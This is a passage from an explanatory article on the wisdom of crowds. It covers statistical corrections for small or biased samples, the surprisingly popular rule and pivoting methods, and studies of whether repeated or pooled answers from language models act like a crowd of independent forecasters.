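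The researchers asked 216 students, in groups of 12, to estimate 36 quantities. After first answering each question, a student saw between 1 and 11 answers from others in the group and could then revise. In one condition the researchers chose which answers to show at random, and in another they chose the ones closest to the group's median. In the third they divided the logarithm of the median by 0.9, which gives a higher number, and showed the answers closest to that. All the answers were real, but the students didn't know how the researchers had chosen them.

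The group's accuracy improved most in the third condition. Students also gave more weight to answers above their own than to answers below, so seeing several answers somewhat reduced the underestimation even without the shift.

Like any attempt to offset one bias with another, this works only if the organiser knows the direction and rough size of the error. The result of the 0.9 rule also depends on the units. The rule would correct a median guess of 900 km to about 1,900 km, but if the same guess were expressed in metres, it would correct it to the equivalent of about 4,100 km. An organiser would need to check the rule on similar questions in the same units.

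### Helpful and harmful influence

When people exchange only numbers, influence mostly changes how much each original guess counts. That helps if the extra weight goes to people who are closer to the truth, as it seems to have done in Becker's equal networks. It can help or hurt if the weight goes to whoever spoke first or has the most connections. It hurt in Simoiu and colleagues' study, where participants copied the consensus even when it had started badly. A widely shared bias survives this reweighting unless some members are free of it or the organiser pushes the other way, as in *Crowd control*.

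Discussion can bring in facts and reasoning that weren't in anyone's first guess, but it can also spread a lopsided selection of facts. Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, give an example in which five facts favour the better of two options and four favour the worse one. Three people each know three of the facts. Two of them know two facts for the better option and one for the worse, so the majority initially favours the better option. The third person disagrees and reveals two more facts for the worse option. Although the first two now know more, they change their minds, and all three vote for the worse option. In very large groups in this model, supporters of the better option can win the others back by revealing their own facts, if enough of them remain after the first reversal.

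*Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds* reaches a related conclusion using a different model. It finds that discussion before a vote usually helps. In all four exceptions, the group gives too much weight to evidence that many members already share.

These models assume that people say what they know. Lorenz and colleagues deliberately left group pressure and authority out of their experiment, but a committee with a powerful chair has both. *Talk isn't always cheap* (2026), a theoretical study of organisations, warns that pressure to conform can spread through a group until people with different views stop speaking up. Collecting written answers before the discussion at least preserves a record of what each person thought.

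## Can a small sample be corrected to stand in for the whole crowd?

An organiser who can't reach more people may still be able to correct the answers already collected. Some corrections require facts about the crowd or about past questions, while others only require asking the same people an extra question. Several of them reduce bias but increase sampling error, so they can make estimates from very small groups less accurate.

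### Reweighting

Suppose that 70% of a crowd are novices and 30% are professionals, and that ten of them estimate how many days a building job will take. Four novices reply, with a mean of 90 days, and six professionals, with a mean of 120. The plain mean is 108 days, but it gives professionals 60% of the weight when they are only 30% of the crowd. Reweighting gives each group its share of the crowd instead:

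0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 120 = 99 days

This removes the selection bias that comes from having too many professionals, but the estimate now depends more on a few people. Each novice has 17.5% of the weight and each professional 5%. A standard survey formula divides one by the sum of the squared weights to get the effective sample size:

1/(4 × 0.175² + 6 × 0.05²) ≈ 7.3

The ten answers therefore have as much chance error as about seven answers from a group with the right proportions. If only one novice had replied, that person would have 70% of the weight, and the ten answers would have as much chance error as two from such a group.

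Whether reweighting improves accuracy depends on how much the groups differ. If estimates within each group have a standard deviation of 20 days, the typical sampling error is 6.3 days for the plain mean and 7.4 for the reweighted one. But the plain mean also has a selection bias equal to three-tenths of the difference between the groups. Reweighting is therefore more accurate overall if novices and professionals differ by more than about 13 days, and here they seem to differ by 30.

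Reweighting fails if the novices who replied differ from the novices who didn't. Suppose the novices who replied average 90 days, but all the crowd's novices would average 110. The crowd centre is then 113 days, so the plain mean is 5 days too low and the reweighted one is 14 days too low, because reweighting gave more influence to novices with unusually low estimates. For reweighting to work, the correlation in Meng's formula between replying and answering high has to be zero within each group. The 2024 election study failed in much the same way, despite its matching. Reweighting on more traits might help, but it splits a small sample into tiny groups, some of them empty.

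Reweighting also does not correct crowd bias. If the job takes 120 days, the professionals were right, and reweighting moved the estimate from 12 days too low to 21 days too low. An organiser who has evidence that the professionals are better judges should give their estimates more weight instead of matching the sample to the crowd.

### Correcting a known tendency

An organiser who knows the answers to similar past questions can estimate the crowd bias and subtract it. Kao and colleagues did this with their jars of objects. As the true number J rose, the mean μ and standard deviation s of the logarithms of people's guesses rose in a regular way:

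μ = 0.87 ln J + 0.68

s = 0.16 ln J − 0.30

The expected median guess is e^μ, so the organiser can run the first equation backwards to get J from the median:

corrected median = exp((ln median − 0.68)/0.87)

For example, the equation predicts a median guess of 559 for a jar of 659 objects, and the correction turns 559 back into 659. The corrected mean applies the same idea to e^(μ + s²/2), and turns a mean guess of 27,600 into about 22,000. A third method, maximum likelihood, finds the number of objects whose predicted spread of guesses best fits the actual guesses. It can use the amount of disagreement to estimate the number, because people disagree more about fuller jars.

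In simulations, each corrected measure was more accurate than each of five ordinary aggregates in 58% to 78% of trials, and maximum likelihood did best. The gains were smaller with samples of real guesses, where the corrected mean beat only three of the five ordinary aggregates.

The equations came from more than 800 guesses, but an organiser could use fewer. In the simulations, maximum likelihood needed about 80 past guesses at jars with known contents to beat all five ordinary aggregates, while the corrected mean needed 105 and the corrected median 175. With real guesses, all three methods needed about 200.

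These corrections remove much of the crowd bias but leave the new group's sampling error, which correcting the median slightly increases. If a small group's median is 20% above the crowd's, its corrected median is 23% too high. With four guesses at a very full jar, an ordinary aggregate could be the better choice, but with 64 guesses the corrected measures tended to do better.

A correction from one task may not suit another. For a median guess of 10,000, Kao and colleagues' equation gives about 18,100, while the rule that Jayles and colleagues used gives about 27,800. Both raise the estimate, but the second raises it by more than twice as much.

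The corrections also assume that people answered alone. When Kao and colleagues simulated ten rounds in which people saw and reacted to each other's guesses, the maximum-likelihood estimate became much less accurate, particularly for full jars. The corrected mean hardly changed, so it is the safer choice if people may have talked.

### Asking about other voters

Without past questions, the organiser needs another sign of what the sample is missing. People who resisted influence seemed to be more accurate in Becker's networks, but this isn't always the case. In one of Kao and colleagues' experiments, 231 of 602 people ignored what they were told about others' guesses, and they were no more accurate than the rest.

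People can also report what they know about each other. Before an election, a pollster can ask respondents who they think will win instead of how they will vote. Respondents have heard from friends and colleagues, so each answer may reflect many voters. Suppose that 54% of voters support candidate A, and that each respondent knows the votes of 21 randomly chosen people and expects whoever leads among them to win. About 64% of respondents would expect A to win. In a random sample of 101 people, a majority would support A 79% of the time, but a majority would expect A to win more than 99% of the time.

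The economists David Rothschild and Justin Wolfers used state results from past US presidential elections to compare two poll questions: whom people intended to vote for and who they expected to win. In 77 cases the answers pointed to different winners, and the question about expectations was right in 60 of them. But the acquaintances who inform people's expectations aren't a random sample of voters, and people also form expectations from the same news. In 2016 most Americans expected Hillary Clinton to become president, and asking more of them wouldn't have corrected that error.

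A social-circle poll asks for more detail, namely what share of a respondent's friends, relatives and acquaintances will vote for each candidate. This can reduce selection bias as well as sampling error, because respondents describe people who would never answer a poll. Suppose that voters are evenly split but the poll reaches 60 supporters of A and 40 of B. If 70% of everyone's contacts vote the same way as they do, the average reported support for A is

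0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%

so the selection bias falls from ten points to four. If people knew only voters who agreed with them, it would stay at ten. Galesic and several colleagues reported in 2018 that questions about social circles predicted the 2016 US and 2017 French presidential elections better than questions about people's own intentions.

Neither kind of poll needs a special sample size, and both need the fewest respondents when those respondents know many different people. But both polls are for predicting what the crowd will do. On a question of fact, even a perfect report of everyone else's answers would give only the centre of those answers, which may be wrong.

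### The surprisingly popular answer

People's predictions of each other's answers can also correct a mistaken majority. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person to give an answer and predict the percentage of people who will give each answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, probably because they knew it was a large, historic city, and they expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no probably knew the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be outvoted. The average predicted share of yes votes was therefore higher than the actual share, which made "no", the correct answer, the surprisingly popular one.

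Weighting votes by confidence doesn't solve the problem, because the people who said yes were about as confident as those who said no. Prelec and colleagues also show that it can fail even when people are perfectly rational. In their idealised example, two questions produce identical votes and confidence levels but have opposite correct answers.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
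|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

In this model, people know how the vote would go if the statement were true and if it were false, but they don't know which it is. For Philadelphia, 95% would vote yes if the statement were true and 67% if it were false. Everyone predicts a figure between those two, so the actual yes vote of 67% is surprisingly low. For Columbia, 67% would vote yes if the statement were true and 17% if it were false, so the same 67% is surprisingly high.

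The rule needs only a few of these ideal respondents, who predict each other better than real people do. On the Philadelphia question, it would be right about 90% of the time with ten of them and 98% with 30, whereas a majority vote of ten would be right only about 15% of the time.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions, with 20 to 51 people in each study. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall, 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on trivia. It also helped with the prices of artworks, where people guess low because they know that expensive pieces are rare. For a work worth $100,000, an average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect needed only about a quarter of the votes to choose a high price.

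Some of these questions suited the method unusually well. Every question about capitals named the state's largest city, which is a tempting wrong answer in most states. The researchers chose the trivia so that majorities in a pilot study got about half of it wrong. On ordinary questions, majorities would make fewer errors for the method to correct. The rule could also seldom change the majority's answer on the trivia, because people usually predicted a nearly even vote, and the surprisingly popular answer is then usually the popular one.

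The surprisingly popular rule reduces crowd bias only if the sample happens to include people who know better and realise that others don't. Forecasts are a harder test, since nobody knows the answer yet. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* tested the rule on sports and elections and found only a slight advantage, even among people who had done well on tests of knowledge.

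### Shared and private information

*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) uses a similar pair of questions for numerical estimates. Each person gives an estimate and predicts the average of the others' estimates. The method is meant to correct for information that everyone has, which a plain average weights too heavily because it influences every estimate.

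Suppose the truth is 140 and a large group has read a report suggesting 100. Each person also has private evidence, which is right on average, and gives it the same weight as the report, so their estimates average 120. When they predict the others' estimates, they know the others have read the report, but they have to guess at the others' private evidence, and their best guess is their own estimate of the truth. Their predictions therefore average 110, halfway between the report and their own estimates.

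The gap between 120 and 110 suggests that the private evidence points higher than the report. Palley and Soll's simplest correction, the minimal pivot, moves the mean estimate up by the size of that gap:

minimal pivot = mean estimate + (mean estimate − mean prediction)

*Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) moves it twice as far. The second column below shows what happens if only half the group has private evidence and the rest repeat the report.

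| | Everyone has private evidence | Half have private evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate | 120 | 110 |
| Mean prediction of others | 110 | 102.5 |
| Minimal pivot | 130 | 117.5 |
| Neutral pivot | 140 | 125 |
| Truth | 140 | 140 |

Rilling proves that in this kind of model, with a large crowd, an organiser can at most double the correction and still be sure of doing at least as well, on average, as the plain mean. The best correction depends on how many people have private evidence and how good it is, which the organiser usually doesn't know.

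Both pivots reduce crowd bias but increase sampling error. In the first column, the minimal pivot makes sampling error 1.5 times as large and the neutral pivot doubles it. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 40, the minimal pivot is more accurate than the plain mean in groups of seven or more, and the neutral pivot is more accurate than the minimal one in groups of 29 or more. Real groups probably need to be larger, because people's predictions of each other's estimates also add noise.

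Rilling compared the methods on 12 datasets, most with 46 to 125 people. Both pivots beat the plain mean in every dataset. The neutral pivot reduced the typical error by 30% in one task about biased coins, 13% for grocery prices, 9% for calories in pictured food and less than 1% for early-round college basketball games. In nine of the 12 datasets, a larger correction would have been best, so some of the bias remained. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the improvements from such later refinements as mild.

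In Palley and Soll's coin experiments, the minimal pivot tended to work best when the true chance of heads was near 50%, and less well when it was near 0% or 100%. No pivot can detect an error that affects private evidence as much as public information. If everyone misjudges a jar in the same way and expects others to see what they see, their estimates match their predictions of others' estimates, and the correction is zero.

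### Guessing twice

If nobody else is available, the organiser can ask the same person again. In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions about percentages, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. They estimated that averaging a person's two guesses was as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.11 people when the second guess was immediate, and from 1.32 people when it came three weeks later.

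In *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment with 611 psychology students. The table shows mean squared errors, in squared percentage points.

| | First guess | Second guess | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, at once | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, after three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, at once | 589 | 615 | 541 |
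| Steegen and colleagues, after three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 |

Averaging the two guesses helped every time, even though the second guesses were worse than the first. The benefit of waiting before the second guess is less certain. The original study found a clear difference between guessing again immediately and waiting three weeks. In the replication, averaging reduced the squared error of the first guess by 48 when the second guess was immediate and by 50 when it came three weeks later.

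The casino contests give a larger test, because many visitors guessed more than once. van Dolder and van den Assem found that ten guesses from one person were worth between 1.6 and 2.0 people. Some of that came from learning, as later guesses were better. To see the limit without learning, split a person's error into the crowd's bias, a personal lean with variance τ² and momentary noise with variance σ². Averaging endless guesses from one person removes only the noise and leaves τ². Averaging n people leaves (τ² + σ²)/n. Setting these equal gives

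n = 1 + σ²/τ²

The personal lean had about twice the variance of the noise, so averaging even an unlimited number of guesses from one person was only as accurate as averaging single guesses from about 1.5 people. Repeated guessing doesn't change selection bias or crowd bias.

Waiting before guessing again seemed to help in the casino. Averaging two guesses reduced the squared error by 16% to 18% when a visitor entered both at the same time, and by about 30% when the guesses were more than five weeks apart. But visitors chose when to guess again and could talk to others in the meantime, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment with assigned delays would give.

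### Mixing quick and careful answers

An organiser can also try to make people's errors less alike by having them think in different ways. In *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, Keck and Tang (2020) told some people to answer by intuition within 7 or 10 seconds and others to take their time and reason carefully. A third group got no such instructions. Keck and Tang then compared averages from each group with averages of half quick and half careful answers.

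| Task and group size | Quick | Careful | No instructions | Half quick, half careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of historical events, 48 people | 82 years | 88 years | 79 years | 52 years |
| Football match probabilities, 31 people | 14.3 points | 15.9 points | 15.7 points | 10.5 points |
| Body weight from a photograph, 30 people | 33.5 lb | 27.2 lb | 28.8 lb | 19.8 lb |

The figures are average errors, except that the football forecasts are compared with betting odds instead of results. The advantage was smaller in small groups. For historical dates, a mixed pair missed by 141 years and a pair without instructions by 144. A mixed group of ten missed by 77 years and a group of ten without instructions by 94.

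These gains are large for a change that takes almost no effort, and the photograph study was preregistered and included 3,695 people. But the gains are hard to explain. If the quick and careful groups had erred in the same direction on every photograph, the mixed group's error would have been about 30 lb, midway between theirs. Its error was only 19.8 lb, so the two groups must often have erred in opposite directions, and mixing them cancelled some of the crowd bias that each had separately. Keck and Tang did not measure what people were thinking, so it is unclear why intuitive and reasoned estimates of a stranger's weight would err in opposite directions, or on which other questions they would. Keck and Tang expect mixing to do harm in tasks such as formal logic, where quick answers are much worse than careful ones.

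## Do several answers from language models count as a crowd?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, normally chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. An organiser who is short of people could ask one model many times or several models once each, and average the answers. Both methods are cheap, but averaging cancels different errors in each.

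### One model many times, or many models once

All the answers that one model might give to a question form a crowd, and each answer it gives is a random draw from that crowd. Averaging more answers reduces the sampling error in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, but does not reduce the gap between the model's average answer and the truth. Adding other models can also reduce that gap if some models' average answers are too high and others' are too low.

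Suppose each answer's error has three unrelated parts. One is common to all models on that question, with a mean square of A. Another is peculiar to the model (B), and the last is the randomness of the single answer (C). For m equally accurate models asked q times each,

mean squared error = A + B/m + C/(mq)

Asking the same models again shrinks only the last term, while adding models shrinks the last two. Neither reduces A.

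*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* analyses 2.5 million answers by 15 models to 529 Fermi questions, with errors measured in powers of ten. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, and those of two answers from different models 0.59. If one answer has a squared error of 1, these correlations imply that A is about 0.59, B 0.32 and C 0.09. The table follows from the formula, and its last row is an extrapolation because the study had only 15 models.

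| Answers averaged | Squared error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 from one model | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| 30 from one model | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| 1 from each of 5 models | 0.67 | 1.49 |
| 6 from each of 5 models | 0.66 | 1.52 |
| 1 from each of 30 models | 0.60 | 1.65 |

On the study's main measure, which uses absolute errors and caps very large ones, 30 answers from one model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. The answers scattered independently around the model's average, so averaging reduced the scatter as the square-root rule predicts, but the average itself was wrong. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, the error would have fallen by 74% to 79%.

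Making the answers more varied didn't help. In four of the models, raising the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) made the answers spread out about four times as much, but it changed the error of a ten-answer average by about 1% at most.

Some of the shared error was predictable. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover typically around two million. With 30 answers, a correction based on questions with known answers increased the gain from 1.5% to 4.3%. The correction couldn't remove most of each model's error, because that error was specific to the question.

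The real models also differed in accuracy, which mattered more than variety. Mixing five models of similar accuracy gave errors 6.6% smaller than those models' own averages. But none of the 4,928 possible mixtures of two to five models was significantly better than repeated answers from the most accurate model. The models were fairly small and ran without extended reasoning, so these figures may not apply to larger ones.

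Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, tested three large commercial models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked each model the same eight estimation questions 30 times, and also pooled ten answers from each model. Claude's answers varied little on some questions. When it predicted a retailer's 2024 share price from earlier prices, the average of its 30 answers was off by as much as its typical answer, because all 30 were too low.

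Pooling helped most on the cost of rebuilding the New York subway, where Claude tended to guess low and the other two high. The typical answer in the pool was off by 110% and the pool's average by 72%, but the average of Claude's 30 answers was off by only 41%. Across the eight questions, the pool's average was the most accurate on three, Gemini's on three and Claude's on two. As with select crowds of people, an organiser would have needed to know beforehand which model to trust.

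### Twelve models and 925 people

The first well-known comparison with a human crowd used models that are now long out of date. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked 12 models for the probabilities of 31 events in a Metaculus tournament, usually three times each. They took the median for each question and compared it with the median forecast of the 925 people who had made at least one prediction in the tournament. The models' Brier score was 0.20 and the people's was 0.19, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

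With 31 questions, the test could rule out only a difference larger than about 0.08, which is a large difference on this scale. It is also unclear whether combining the models was worthwhile, because GPT-4 alone scored 0.15.

The models' forecasts were also biased towards "yes". They averaged 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. A constant bias of 12 percentage points adds about 0.015 to a Brier score, so it explains only a small part of the crowd's score of 0.20.

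AI forecasters have improved a great deal since then. In 2026 the organisers of ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with human superforecasters, reported that the two were probably equally accurate. But better individual forecasts don't necessarily make a better crowd, because the models may still make the same mistakes as one another.

### How alike are their forecasting errors?

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured how closely the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were correlated. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each model gave probabilities for 568 Metaculus questions that had already been settled, and Spiro calculated the errors by subtracting the outcome (0 or 1) from each forecast. The correlations between pairs of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, averaging 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably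 seen in training made little difference.

Spiro says the three models are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters, but the formula for effective sample size gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or 1.18. The 1.3 figure is the upper limit for any number of such models.

Some of the correlation comes from the events themselves rather than from bad judgment. Suppose every event has a 50% chance of happening, and two forecasters working separately give estimates that scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points. Both forecasts are too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of 0.92 even though the forecasters share no mistaken beliefs. Spiro contrasts the models' 0.77 with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, citing Mannes and colleagues. But the people in the studies described earlier were mostly estimating quantities, where this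 problem doesn't arise.

Unpredictable events probably don't fully explain the models' shared errors. The Metaculus community scored 0.084 on the same questions, about half the models' scores of 0.161 to 0.183 (lower is better), so better forecasts were possible. Some of that difference may come from news, which the community could follow and the models could not look up. Three models that lack the same news will tend to be wrong together.

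Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had passed into human forecasts. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, he compared the community's forecast shortly before the release with its forecast at least two months after. The forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' later answers, but they had also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro detected no influence from the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out such an effect.

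People may instead have influenced the models. Before ChatGPT, people overestimated probabilities on largely the same topics as the models later did, perhaps because the models had learned from human writing. That comparison covers only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared afterwards.

Some newer models are more alike than others. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, who work for a forecasting company, gave five models the same kind of background research on 113 Metaculus questions. They tried every way of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one model. The best combination had two forecasts from a model specially trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

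Replacing Grok 4 with the best alternative lowered the team's score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points. Grok was third in individual accuracy, but its forecasts differed more from the others'. The researchers chose and scored the teams on the same 113 questions, so a different team might well do best on another set.

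### When a vote makes things worse

Shared mistakes are a bigger problem in votes, where a popular wrong answer can win. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers even more often, including when they came from different companies. The questions may partly explain this, since the ones that good models still get wrong may have an especially tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key.

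In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If the models' errors had been unrelated, a vote of 15 should have corrected most of them, though some of the vote's shortfall presumably came from including weaker models.

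These votes did worse than the best member, but that doesn't prove that a smaller group would have done better. Orzechowski, Sienkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested group size directly in *When the crowd gets it wrong*, using simpler programs that sort items into two classes, such as edible and poisonous mushrooms. In their version of Kao and Couzin's two-cue model, some programs learned from separate examples, which stood in for the separate cue, and others learned from the same few dozen examples, which stood in for the shared cue. For each item, they formed a group of up to 100 at random from the two kinds and took a majority vote.

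Under some conditions, accuracy peaked at a medium group size and then fell, and in some cases the full panel of 100 was the least accurate size, worse even than a single program. But the researchers found this effect clearly in only a few of the more than a dozen datasets they examined. It appeared mostly when the programs made almost identical decisions, and it faded when their training sets overlapped less or were larger. The study is therefore evidence that the small-group advantage can occur in working classifiers, but not that it is common.

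### Models that discuss the answer

Discussion might reduce the errors that remain after averaging, as it did for the groups of five in Buenos Aires. To test this, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues gave small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 14 photographs of a jar holding between 38 and 589 plastic disks, with a one-euro coin beside it for scale. Each model estimated each photograph 12 times. The researchers then formed groups with one answer from each model, and had the models exchange short messages until they agreed. The table gives errors on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and its last column converts them into factors.

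| Estimate | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.230 | factor of 3.0 |
| Average of three different models | 0.195 | factor of 2.8 |
| Answer agreed by the three | 0.164 | factor of 2.5 |
| One model, asked again after the discussion | 0.159 | factor of 2.5 |

Averaging three answers instead of using one lowered the squared error by 0.035. A larger crowd of separate answers could not have lowered it much further, because the three already include every model and more answers would reduce only the error from randomness. Averaging three answers removes two-thirds of that error, so even if the whole reduction of 0.035 came from there, only 0.018 would remain. If the averaging is done on the logarithmic scale, the squared error of separate answers would therefore level off at about 0.18 or higher, above the 0.164 that a single group reached by discussion. In the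 experiment, the average of 12 groups' agreed answers was clearly more accurate than the average of all 36 separate answers.

The best single model was even more accurate. Google's model beat the mixed groups on the jars and in forecasts of the 2026 football World Cup, but was the weakest of the three at judging research papers. An organiser who picked it because it did well on the jars would have chosen badly for the papers.

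*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) found a smaller benefit with larger models. On 202 Metaculus questions, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read each other's forecasts and reasons and then revised their own. When all three had the same background information, the exchange reduced their error by about 4% on a score that penalises confident mistakes heavily. Groups of three copies of one model did slightly worse after the exchange, though the difference could be due to chance.

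Agreement among copies of a model can also be falsely reassuring. In the study of Fermi questions, three rounds of debate made the copies almost unanimous, cutting the spread of their answers by 93%, but barely changed their shared error. Having each copy revise its answer without seeing the others helped at least as much.

### What carries over from people

The arithmetic of sample size is the same for models and people. Different models' errors on the Fermi questions were less strongly correlated than those of the professional economists forecasting growth. With both models and people, asking the same member again is a weak substitute for adding a new one.

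Recommended group sizes are numbers of different people, so they don't carry over easily to answers from a language model. Five answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from five people.

Random sampling is also less useful with models, because a list of available models doesn't represent a population, such as an electorate, that an organiser would normally want to know about. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, made more similar errors, so a long list may contain many near-duplicates. An organiser has more reason to choose models for accuracy and variety than to draw them at random.

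Choosing models well should be easier than choosing people well, since a model can answer hundreds of past questions quickly. But the answers may have been in the model's training data, which would make its record look better than its forecasts of new events. Spiro flagged 27% of his questions as probably affected.

Models may be most useful as additional members of a human crowd. Schoenegger and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast better after seeing the human median, but simply averaging the human and machine forecasts did better still. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described an AI system that was less accurate than the consensus of prediction markets, but combining the two was more accurate than the consensus alone.
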